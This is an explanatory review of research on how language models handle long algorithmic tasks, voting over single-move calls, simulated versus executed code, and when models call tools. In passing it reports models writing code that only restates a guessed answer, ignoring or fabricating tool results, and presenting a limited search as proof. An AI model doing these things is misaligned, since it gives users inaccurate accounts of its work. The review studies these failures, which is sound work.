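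Both models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They got stuck in loops, often repeating the moves that had led them back to an earlier position. This fits the finding that o4-mini's mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi came mostly from choosing the wrong move, which a model can still do when it has an accurate board. The team ran each test only once, so the exact puzzle sizes at which the models failed are uncertain.

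Su and colleagues also tested the models on whole solutions with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, but accuracy still fell to almost zero by eight disks.

### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, a team mostly from the company Cognizant got a language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making 1,048,575 moves without a mistake (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write long reasoning before it answers, and gave it no tools. The reliability came from the software that called the model.

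The model gave one move per call. The prompt contained a strategy for any even number of disks, the current position and the previous move. That is enough information to choose the next move, so the model never has to remember how far it has got. Under a standard rule of this kind, if the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the smallest disk now moves one rod to the right, or from the third rod back to the first. Otherwise, the next move is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

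For each move, the software did the following:

1. It sent the same prompt to the model several times. Each answer had to give the next move and the position after it.
2. It threw away answers that broke the required format or ran past 750 tokens.
3. It counted identical answers as votes and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.
4. It accepted that answer and put the new position into the prompt for the next move.

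Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and every wrong answer is the same, which is the worst case for the vote. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect solution, if errors are independent.

| Lead required | Perfect solution if 99% of answers are right | Perfect solution if 99.9% of answers are right |
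|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real contest) | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 2 votes | almost 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes a wrong decision about 100 times rarer when 99% of answers are right, and about 1,000 times rarer when 99.9% are. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle needs only a slightly larger lead.

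Voting on long answers works badly because the model may almost never produce a fully correct one. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would write 10,000 correct moves in a row only about once in 22,000 attempts. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost of solving the puzzle rises exponentially with the number of moves per call, but that with one move per call it rises only slightly faster than the puzzle's length.

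Short calls also prevent the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, because each call contains only one accepted position and one previous move. As the number of disks grew, the error rate per move stayed about the same, unlike in the long answers in Apple's experiments.

Voting still can't correct mistakes that the answers share, but these were rare. In two test runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong in both. During the full puzzle, however, some moves produced repeated errors, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers reduced this problem. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding badly formatted answers, instead of repairing them, also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

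The method requires someone to know a great deal in advance:

- a correct strategy for the whole task
- a way to divide the task into small steps
- a description of the current state that contains everything the next step needs
- the number of steps, or some other way to tell when the task is finished

The right answer must also be more likely than any particular wrong one at every step. The researchers could check this beforehand because they knew the correct answer to every step, but people would rarely know those answers for a task whose result they need.

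Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle, and present it as a test of reliability. Their system needed at least three answers for each move, so it called the model more than 3 million times to produce a list that a few lines of code could also produce. Their result shows that a model can take part in a very long procedure without errors if ordinary software tracks its progress and checks its work, but not that the model could manage the procedure alone.

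### Steps that voting cannot fix

In March 2026, Pushkin and Abbé tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and a large Qwen3 reasoning model, on two of Apple's puzzles. They put the solution strategy in the prompt and didn't allow tools. For Checker Jumping, they explained how to recognise and avoid losing positions, so the model could choose each move without a search. Asking for one move per call generally worked better than asking for the whole solution, but it wasn't always reliable, even with voting.

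In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move, so a vote among repeated answers could correct its mistakes. In Checker Jumping, it got most moves right almost every time, but it got a few wrong more than half the time. On those few moves, voting makes the right answer less likely to be chosen. If 40% of answers are right and the rest share the same mistake, the right answer wins only 23% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and less than 2% of the time when it needs a lead of ten.

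The hard moves differed from model to model, so they are not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle. How hard a move was also depended on where the model started. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started at that position. When it started one move earlier and wrote several moves in a row, it got the same move right 74% of the time, and when it started two moves earlier, 100% of the time.

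Pushkin and Abbé built a method that uses this effect. The software first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they differ, it prompts the model for runs of eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before. It discards runs that contradict moves it has already accepted, then chooses the next move by a vote among the remaining runs. The table shows the share of 50 attempts that solved the puzzle.

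| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Model | Voting on single moves | With eight-move runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | o4-mini | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | o4-mini | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | o4-mini | 0% | 76% |
| 15 | 255 | GPT-5.2 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | GPT-5.2 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | GPT-5.2 | 0% | 80% |

GPT-5.2's success rate with simple voting jumps from 0% to 96% and back to 0% as the puzzle grows. If the model consistently gets even one move wrong, every attempt fails, and whether such a move occurs depends on the exact size of the puzzle. Success with 16 checkers therefore doesn't guarantee that the same system would work with 15.

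The extra reliability requires many more tokens. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per attempt, or roughly 36,000 per move, compared with 1.5 million in total for simple voting. Both o4-mini and GPT-5.2 ran at low reasoning effort, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these sizes aren't the limit of what current models can do.

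## Experiments that separate writing code from running it

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write a program for the Tower of Hanoi, but it couldn't reliably list the moves itself. Code might help such a model because a programming language expresses a solution more clearly than English, by requiring the model to name every quantity and put the steps in order. Or it might help only because a computer carries out the steps without mistakes. Comparing written reasoning with a code interpreter can't separate these explanations, because it changes both the language of the solution and what executes it.

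### The same program, simulated and run

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, added a condition that changes one thing at a time. They tested models on each problem in three ways:

- **Prose:** The model reasons in words, and the prompt forbids code.
- **Simulated code:** The model writes a Python program, works through it in text as if it were the computer, and states the result.
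- **Run code:** Software runs that same program in Python and takes the output as the answer.

For 4,738 × 6,259, the program might be `print(4738 * 6259)`. A model that simulates this code instead of running it still has to work out the product itself. If code helps because it is clear, simulated code should beat prose. If it helps because a computer runs it, simulated code should do about as well as prose, and run code should beat both.

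The 40 tasks included arithmetic, sorting, string matching, routes through networks and hard optimisation problems such as the travelling salesman. Across these tasks there were 1,113 problems, all with answers that software can check. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, attempted every problem with each of three random seeds, giving 20,034 comparisons.

The models answered 17.21% of problems correctly when they reasoned in prose, 17.37% when they wrote code and simulated running it, and 48.84% when the code was actually run. Writing a program without running it made no detectable difference compared with prose (0.15 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61). Running the program added 31.47 points (interval 29.20 to 33.71).

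Each program is both simulated and run, so each pair of answers falls into one of four groups: both right, both wrong, only the simulated answer right, or only the executed answer right. Tong and colleagues report that the two groups with only one right answer make up 33.08% and 1.61% of pairs, which leaves 65.31% for the other two combined.

| | Python's answer right | Python's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
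| Model's simulation right | 15.76% | 1.61% |
| Model's simulation wrong | 33.08% | 49.55% |

Pairs that agree don't affect the difference in accuracy, so the gap is 33.08 − 1.61 = 31.47 points. The table also measures execution failure directly. The model wrote a program that produced the right answer in 48.84% of cases, and in about two thirds of those (33.08 / 48.84) it got the answer wrong when it simulated the program itself.

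Models rarely reached the correct answer by noticing a bug while working through their program. When the program gave a wrong answer, the simulation gave the right one only about 3% of the time, and some of those successes may have come from models that ignored their program and solved the problem another way.

Running the code raised all six models' scores but changed their ranking. In prose, scores ranged from 12.7% for Mixtral 8x22B to 23.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the models' code was run, scores ranged from 42.1% for Mixtral to 52.7% for Codestral, a model specialised in programming that scored only 15.0% in prose. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from first place to fifth.

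### Translating programs back into prose

Prose and simulated code might have tied because code states the solution better but is harder for a model to follow without running it. To check this, Tong and colleagues had three models translate their programs into English. They then added each translation to the original question and asked for an answer, using 1,000 problems per model. Accuracy was higher with the translations than with the question alone, and it didn't differ significantly from accuracy with the reasoning that the models had originally written in prose. The programs therefore seem to contain most of the useful information in the prose.

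For Claude Haiku 4.5, the match was less close. When the translator's prompt included ten example translations, the model got 39.0% right from the question alone, 52.0% with a translated program and 56.5% with its original prose. With no examples, it got 42.4% with the translated program and 55.7% with the original prose. One likely reason for the gap is that written reasoning can include intermediate results, whereas a program contains only the instructions for computing them.

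Tong and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear model, that code is at least as good a basis for an answer as prose. They assume that both contain the same essential information and that prose adds only irrelevant variation in wording. That is close to assuming the conclusion, so the experiments are better evidence.

### Why half the programs failed

Code that is run exactly as written can still fail because the program itself is wrong. When code was run, 70% of failures were programs that finished but returned a wrong answer. Another 12% crashed, 9% had Python syntax errors and 9% timed out. The mix varied by model. About a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures were timeouts, and about a third of Mixtral's were crashes.

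Python ran each program once, and the model never received the result. In the usual tool loop, the model receives the error message and can try again, so it might fix many of the crashes and timeouts. A wrong answer produces no error message, so the model would have to check its work to find the mistake.

Failures also clustered by type of task. Tong and colleagues grouped the tasks by how fast the required work grows with input size. The table below combines the groups in which every score was zero.

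| Tasks | Problems | Prose | Simulated code | Run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic arithmetic | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| Hard optimisation and routing | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| Tasks whose work grows with the square of the input | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| Binary search | 35 | 22.4% | 28.6% | 32.9% |
| Selection and string matching | 135 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Fast sorting, scheduling, convex hulls and others | 106 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

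The zeros are suspicious, because any of these models can write the one line of Python needed to sort a list. A mismatch between the format of the answers and what the benchmark expected is a more likely cause than bad programming, although the paper doesn't investigate this. Without the last two groups, the scores would be about 21% in prose, 21% with simulated code and 61% with run code, so the low overall score probably understates what running code can do.

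Some of the 53-point gap on the optimisation tasks may come from access to ready-made solvers in the Python environment's libraries, such as SciPy and PuLP. A program can call a solver in a single line, but a model that simulates the program has to work out what the solver would return without seeing its steps. The gap was still 39 points on basic arithmetic, which needs no solver.

### Stronger models gain less

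None of the six models was among the strongest available in 2026. Tong and colleagues also ran a smaller test of 350 problems on two stronger models, and similar tests on models specialised in coding.

| Model | Prose | Simulated code | Run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% (149 of 350) | 41.4% (145 of 350) | 54.0% (175 of 324) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% (174 of 330) | 73.4% (116 of 158) | 77.5% (107 of 138) |
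| Grok Code Fast 1 | 47.7% (167 of 350) | 47.7% (167 of 350) | 56.0% (159 of 284) |

The totals differ because the percentages apparently leave out answers that the software couldn't read. If those answers counted as wrong, GPT-5.4 would still score 50% with run code. Claude Opus 4.6, which is missing more than half of its run-code answers, would fall to 31%, well below its score with prose, and Grok's advantage from running code would disappear. Of the three, only GPT-5.4 clearly repeats the original pattern, with a gap between simulated and run code of 9 to 13 points instead of 31.

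Srivastava and colleagues also found that a small model gained the most from tools. On their 44 algorithmic tasks, taking tools away lowered overall accuracy by about 17% for GPT-5 and 16% for GPT-5-mini, but by 44% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three.

The gap is small on textbook science problems. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models 436 calculation problems from 13 textbooks on the atmosphere and environment. Models answered either by writing a Python function, which software ran, or by reasoning in prose. For models that can program competently, the two scores differed by no more than about 3 points. The best model, GPT-5.5 with written reasoning, got 97.6% right when it wrote code.

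These problems test execution less severely than Tong's. Most need few steps, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the reference value, which left room for small arithmetic errors. Code helped on the longer problems, some of which require finding a particle's diameter from an equation whose correction factor depends on that diameter. The standard solution is to guess a value, compute a better one and repeat until it stops changing. In prose, models often stopped after one round or only said that more were needed, whereas a program can repeat the step until the value converges.

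Prose also used about 1.5 times as many tokens as code over the full set, and on three difficult problems it exceeded the output limit. The longest problem, with 11 parts, took fewer than 40 lines of Python. The strongest models' remaining mistakes were mostly ones that running code can't fix. A model would apply a familiar formula even though the problem described conditions where it doesn't hold.

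Models that program badly scored lower with code than in prose. Two models specialised in climate science, for example, scored between 0.8% and 3.1% with code.

Training can improve models' ability to simulate code, so the gap between writing code and running it isn't permanent. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports that models trained on step-by-step explanations of real program runs, then rewarded for predicting outputs correctly, could simulate programs they had written themselves. It also reports that using these simulations to choose between solutions or repair them improved the models' results in competitive programming.

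Running code can also help with work other than calculation. In *I-PTC* (2026), models wrote programs that called other tools directly and passed results from one to the next, so the models didn't have to read and copy every intermediate result. This worked better than ordinary tool calls for every model tested. But the GPT models could write out their reasoning only in the code condition, so their improvement may be partly due to that.

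### Apple's puzzles with a code interpreter

Apple had barred tools from its puzzle experiments, but two other teams soon repeated some of them with Python.

*Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 3 and the reasoning version of each. Each model made five attempts at each of six sizes of all four puzzles, from 3 to 13 (counted in disks, checkers of each colour, pairs or blocks). Besides direct prompting and a code interpreter, the paper tested two methods that left execution to the model. In one, the model simulated its own code, much as in Tong's experiment. In the other, it could spread its answer over up to five calls and pass notes from each call to the next. The table totals the four models' successes, out of 120 attempts per cell.

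| Puzzle | No tool | Simulated code | Notes between calls | Run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 39 | 39 | 38 | 120 |
| Checker Jumping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| River Crossing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Blocks World | 31 | 45 | 47 | 78 |

The Tower of Hanoi results closely match the conclusion of the larger experiment. Simulating code did not change the total number of puzzles solved, while running it solved the puzzle every time, even with 13 disks. Without Python, no model solved it with nine or more disks.

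In Blocks World, the models had to devise a method instead of recalling a famous one, and written reasoning greatly improved their programs. When their code was run, both reasoning models solved all 30 of their puzzles, while the standard version of Qwen 3 solved 12 of 30 and DeepSeek-V3 solved 6. Each model's score with this method was the same at every puzzle size, which suggests that a program usually worked for all sizes or for none. The 120 attempts therefore amount to far fewer than 120 independent tests.

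The River Crossing results need more caution. All 24 successes with executed code came from DeepSeek-R1, which succeeded four times out of five at each size. Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, but with a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. If the boat held three, the 16 successes with 7 to 13 pairs can't be valid, and the software that checked the answers must have been faulty. Su and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size.

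Song and colleagues take the complete failure on Checker Jumping as a sign that some reasoning problems are still too hard for models with tools. However, the puzzle's difficulty is unlikely to be the cause. With three checkers of each colour, there are only 140 possible arrangements, so a simple program that tries every legal move would solve it almost instantly. A misleading prompt, a rule that all the models misread or an error in the checking software would better explain the scores of zero, and running the code wouldn't fix any of these.

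*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) focused on River Crossing. Without tools, o4-mini failed every non-trivial version and sometimes concluded that a solvable puzzle was impossible. Given Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved the puzzle for two to five pairs. They usually wrote a breadth-first search, which explores every position reachable in one crossing, then in two, and so on until it finds the goal.

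With 20 pairs and a boat for four, there are too many positions for that method. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a plausible but wrong rule, ran it and presented an invalid list of crossings. o4-mini's first plan was also wrong, but the model had written code to simulate the crossings, which exposed the error. It then switched to moving the pairs together, tested the new plan and produced a correct solution.

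GPT-4o used the code interpreter only to carry out a plan, while o4-mini also used it to test one. This comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves because Khan and colleagues relied on individual chats rather than repeated trials. The 20-pair puzzle also does not require a tool, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the 100-pair version without one.

### When a program's output replaces the argument

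All these experiments counted a correct final answer or list of moves as success. In mathematics, people often also need to know why an answer is right, and a program that finds the answer may not show why. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) uses the term Tool-Induced Myopia for the failure in which a model with a code interpreter reports what the code found instead of the reasoning the problem requires.

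In one of their examples, the task is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash worked through a few pairings by hand, then wrote a program to try every pairing for starting numbers up to a limit. The program found three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6. The model concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions."

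The answer is right, but a search up to a limit can't rule out a larger solution. Showing that no solution starts above 6 would have completed the proof. If the set starts at n, any two of the products add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = 2n² + 6n + 2, and no single product is larger than (n + 4)(n + 5) = n² + 9n + 20. For every n above 6, the first number is larger than the second, so no solution exists. The program then only has to check the starting numbers 1 to 6.

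To measure how often this happens, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues collected 1,679 competition problems for which code is helpful but not sufficient. GPT-5 made that selection. In a check of 40 problems, two of the researchers both agreed with 76% of the ones it had put in this category. The team used 1,000 of the problems to compare seven models with and without a code interpreter, on four measures:

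- **Final answers:** the share the model got right.
- **Preference:** how often GPT-5, acting as judge, found fewer errors in the solution written with the tool than in the one written without it. The judge looked for faults in logic, assumptions, strategy and arithmetic.
- **Missing steps:** the share of steps in a reference solution that didn't appear in the model's solution.
- **Step scores:** the rating from a separate model trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct.

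The last three measures cover only solutions with a correct final answer. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without the tool, then with it.

| Model | Right answers | Missing steps | Judge preferred the tool version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 48.1% → 49.9% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 50.9% |
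| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% → 25.1% | 54.2% → 56.6% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% → 45.7% | 40.2% → 40.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 58.6% |

On average, the tool raised accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%, but it raised the share of missing steps from 46.2% to 48.8% and lowered the step score from 76.7 to 71.1. The judge preferred the version without the tool 52.4% of the time. These effects are modest, and the measures are imperfect. For example, a valid solution that takes a different route from the reference counts as missing steps, which helps explain why nearly half the steps were marked missing even without the tool.

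The two models whose accuracy rose most, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, are exceptions to the pattern on the preference measure. The judge preferred Claude's solutions when it had the tool, even though Claude ran code on 99.8% of the problems. But Claude's step score fell from 77.9 to 57.8, so the two measures give opposite results for the quality of its arguments.

Solutions written with the tool contained fewer errors in arithmetic and algebra, but nearly always more in logic, assumptions and strategy. The gap in quality widened as the number of tool calls grew. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues interpret this as a sign that heavier tool use weakens reasoning, but harder problems could cause both the extra calls and the weaker arguments.

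The researchers then read 70 solutions themselves, ten from each model, and found the problem in 54.3% of them. They had chosen the solutions with the most missing steps from those that both the judge and the step scores marked as weak, so this figure doesn't estimate how common the problem is overall.

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes similar behaviour as a strength. In one of its examples, a model derived a candidate value of √3 from a simple case, then used code to test it in many others. Mathematicians also look for patterns this way before trying to prove them. Whether this is a fault depends on the request. A thorough search may be enough for a user who needs only a number, but it is weaker than a proof, and a user who needs a proof may not notice the difference if the final answer is correct.

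Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies, both only on GPT-4.1. For the simpler one, they added a sentence after each problem instructing the model to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred the resulting solutions to the ordinary tool-assisted ones 52.7% of the time. But accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, which removed most of the tool's benefit.

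The other remedy was direct preference optimisation, a training method that uses pairs of answers to make a model more likely to produce the preferred kind. The preferred solutions came from GPT-4.1 with the extra sentence in its prompt. For the rejected ones, the model rewrote parts of those solutions to rely on code output, without changing the results. After this training, the judge preferred the new solutions 58.2% of the time, and the share of missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%. Accuracy rose to 27.6%, a gain of only about six problems in 1,000, which could be chance. The step score fell from 85.9 to 83.3, so the trained model wrote fuller arguments but its individual steps were no more reliable.

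## Tests of whether models call a tool when they need one

In most of the experiments above, the researchers either required the model to use code or forbade it. In everyday use the model decides, and it can err by answering without a tool it needed (tool underuse) or by calling a tool for a question it would have answered reliably without one (tool overuse).

Researchers test whether a model calls a tool when it needs one by offering the tool, letting the model choose whether to use it, and recording every call. Most also ask the same questions without the tool, because skipping it is a mistake only if the model can't answer reliably by itself.

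### GPT-4o and multiplication in 2024

The best-known test of this kind is now dated, because it used models from 2023 and 2024. In *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) gave three OpenAI models a code interpreter and asked them to multiply whole numbers of different lengths. The prompt contained only the question, with no hint about code.

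GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models, correctly multiplied small numbers in text and very large numbers by writing code. It made mistakes on numbers in between, which were too long for it to multiply in text but apparently not long enough to make it write a program. The paper's appendix gives the totals.

| How GPT-4o answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With code | 77% | 0% |
| In text | 7% | 16% |

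Every mistake was an answer without code. When the researchers required code, GPT-4o got 100%.

The same figures suggest that GPT-4o was a poor judge of which products it could work out without the interpreter. When it chose to answer in text, it was right 30% of the time (7 out of 23). When it had no interpreter and had to answer every question in text, it was right 37% of the time. Its accuracy should have been much higher when it had the choice if it was choosing text for the products it could do. About 30 of its 77 calls were probably for products that it would have got right anyway, assuming that it multiplied equally well in both conditions. Those calls took a little extra time, but it gave 16 wrong answers in text because it didn't call the interpreter when it needed to.

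GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 were much worse at multiplying in text, getting only 15% and 2% of the products right. But they wrote code as soon as the numbers became slightly long, and they got every product right with the interpreter.

### The Game of 24

The second task was a number puzzle. The player gets a few numbers, usually four, and has to combine them with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24, using each number once. For 1, 4, 6 and 12, one solution is 12 × (6 − 4) × 1.

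A program can solve this problem in a moment by trying every possible expression. Four numbers can go in 24 orders, with 64 choices of operators and five ways to place the brackets, which makes at most 7,680 expressions. A model working in text has to guess promising combinations and check them one by one.

Chen and colleagues tried several ways of getting the models to choose between code and text. The table shows the share of puzzles the models solved under four of them.

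| Model | No interpreter | Interpreter, free choice | Interpreter, with an instruction to use code | Model rates both methods first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 18% | 63% | 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15% | 62% | 83% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3% | 92% | 6% | 10% |

GPT-4o never used code when it was free to choose, so the interpreter barely changed its score. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, solved only 3% of the puzzles in text, but with the interpreter it used code every time and solved 92%. In further tests that the paper mentions but doesn't include, GPT-4o began to write code only when the puzzles became extremely hard.

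### The overconfidence hypothesis

Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models are overconfident. In their view, GPT-4o reasoned better in text than the smaller models but relied too much on that ability, so it didn't write code when it should have. The smaller models were more cautious and called the interpreter more often.

Confidence is a plausible explanation for GPT-4o's failure to write code, but the evidence is circular because the researchers inferred the confidence from that same failure. GPT-4o might also have answered in text because its training had made text the usual response to a short puzzle, in which case it needn't have estimated its chances of success.

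A proper test would measure confidence separately from the choice:

1. Ask the model how likely it is to answer each question correctly without code.
2. Have it attempt each question many times without code, to find its real accuracy.
3. Offer the interpreter in a fresh conversation and record whether the model calls it.

If overconfidence explains the missing calls, GPT-4o's estimates should be far too high on the medium-length products where it failed, and it should call the tool more often on questions where its estimates are lower. Lowering its confidence, for instance by showing it a list of its own wrong products, should also make it call more often. If it estimates a 30% chance of being right and still answers in text, something other than overconfidence is responsible.

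The last column of the table comes close to such a test. The model had to rate its confidence in solving the puzzle with code and with text, each from 0 to 10, and then use the method with the higher score. GPT-4o now wrote code for 68% of the puzzles. If it were firmly confident in its text reasoning, it shouldn't have rated code higher so often. However, the prompt also mentioned code as an option, which alone could have caused the change.

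The smaller models are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. After rating both methods, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini each chose text for 97% of the puzzles and failed most of them, but they used code every time when given a free choice. If they had used code because they doubted their text reasoning, they should have rated text low. The prompt told them to begin with text when the two scores were close, which may explain part of this. Even so, their reported confidence poorly predicted when they called the interpreter.

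### Programs that only restate a guess

To get models to use code, Chen and colleagues put "Use code to answer the following question" before each problem, and the models nearly always complied. This worked perfectly for multiplication, because almost the only way to write the program is to have it multiply the numbers directly.

In the Game of 24, the instruction helped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini but cut GPT-3.5's success rate from 92% to 6%. Without the instruction, GPT-3.5 typically wrote a program that tried every order of the numbers until one worked. When given the instruction, it still wrote a program every time, but a different kind. In one of the paper's examples, with the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6, the model first tried a few combinations in words and settled on (6 − 1) × (4 − 3), which it wrongly stated was 24. It then wrote a program that calculated only that expression, which equals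 5. The correct solution, 6 ÷ (1 − 3/4), is hard to guess but easy to find by search.

GPT-4o-mini did something similar even without the instruction. For 1, 4, 6 and 12, one of its guesses was (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, which it checked by running a program that returned 25. Its next guess was (6 × 4) − (12 − 1), which is 13. The computer did the arithmetic correctly each time, but the model did the hard part, the search, without it. Judged only by the number of tool calls, both runs would look like proper use of the tool.

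The wording of the prompt greatly affected how many puzzles the models solved. The team also tried the standard instructions from AutoGen, a software framework for building systems of AI agents. These are much longer and tell the model to plan, write complete programs and check the results. With these instructions and without OpenAI's interpreter, GPT-4o solved 88% of the puzzles and GPT-3.5 solved 91%, but GPT-4o-mini solved only 13%.

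Code was also the wrong choice for some tasks. GPT-4o answered 90% of date questions in one set correctly in text, but only 64% when it had to use code. In one question, Jane left her job on 20 March 2020, 176 days have passed since then, and the model must give the date one year before today. The model wrote a program that took "today" from the computer's clock instead of calculating it from the story.

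The researchers tested a method that avoids the choice between text and code. Each model solved a problem both ways, then compared the two answers and gave a final one. Every method was scored relative to the best result on each of 14 tasks. GPT-4o averaged 88.2 with this method, compared with 83.5 with the interpreter and 80.6 with neither code nor special instructions. Averaged over the models, the method used about 3,700 tokens per question, compared with about 1,000 for the interpreter. GPT-4o also solved only 33% of the Game of 24 puzzles this way, because a model can't choose the correct answer when both of its attempts are wrong.

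### Later tests of the same pattern

Researchers have retested parts of this since 2024, but apparently nobody has repeated the comparison by number of digits on a current model.

The follow-up with the most similar design, *CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o again, using newly generated multiplication problems. GPT-4o answered 11% correctly when given only the question, 75% when it could use the interpreter and 100% when it had to write code. The gap between the last two scores is consistent with the earlier result. The paper also describes GPT-4o writing programs that just contain an answer it has already guessed. The paper's Game of 24 scores probably come from the earlier experiment, because they match the 2024 figures exactly for several methods.

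In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), models that write long reasoning before they answer had an interpreter but began complicated calculations in text and wrote code only afterwards to check the result, which wasted tokens. They also redid the interpreter's calculations in text instead of using its output, which reintroduced the errors that the interpreter was meant to prevent.

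Wu and colleagues come closest to a retest on recent models. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, and their calculator problems included multiplying two to seven numbers and squaring numbers with up to 40 digits. Across all their tasks, which also included web search, whether a model called a tool often did not match whether it needed one.

Models differ widely in how often they search the web. On the search task described earlier, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral never searched, although searching every time would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83. Llama 3.2 3B searched on every question. The larger gpt-oss-120b searched on 30% of the questions, about half as often as would have been best in hindsight. Cheng and colleagues found that, on arithmetic, Llama 3.2 3B skipped a calculator it needed on 39.0% of questions.

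At least some models newer than GPT-4o therefore still underuse tools. It is less clear that current models have the same weakness with medium-length numbers. The best of them can multiply much longer numbers in written reasoning, so any such weakness would now start at longer numbers.

### Lookups that contradict memory

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests models on questions that no model can answer without looking something up, such as the price of a share this morning. Every model needs a tool for these questions, whereas the need for help with a multiplication depends on how well the model multiplies. The benchmark, presented at a workshop in July 2026, has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate.

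In 750 of the tasks, the model needs a tool, and the result contradicts what the model probably learned in training. For example, a model might have learned from old web pages that a share costs around $180, while the tool returns $247.83. The tools are simulated and return fixed results, so Soni knows which value a correct answer must contain. If the answer contains the value from training instead, the model didn't use the tool's result. The other 250 tasks are controls. They include the same tools but concern general knowledge, such as how dollar-cost averaging works, and the model should answer them without calling a tool.

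Each domain has nine tools. The model can call one or answer straight away. If it makes a call, the software returns the result, and the model then writes its answer with no further calls. Soni sorts the failures into four kinds:

- **Tool-Skip:** The task requires a tool, but the model makes no valid call.
- **Result-Ignore:** The model calls the tool, but its answer doesn't reflect the result.
- **Output-Fabrication:** The model calls the tool but adds invented data that the tool didn't return, such as extra figures or dates.
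- **Unnecessary-Tool-Use:** The model calls a tool on a control task.

A set of fixed rules and two language models each label every response, and the majority label is final. The first three rates below are shares of the 750 tasks that need a tool, and the last is a share of the controls.

| Model | Used the tool cleanly | Skipped | Ignored result | Unneeded calls on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
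| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.14% | 14.17% | 5.48% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.00% | 18.57% | 2.02% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.28% | 28.53% | 5.11% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58% | 24.23% | 11.17% | 77.73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 98.39% |

Grok-4.3 did best of the 19 models in the main comparison, though its small lead over the next two could be due to chance. Skip rates ranged from 11.8% to 28.5%. Skipping was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which more often called the tool and then gave a different answer. Fabrication was rare, at 2.4% or less.

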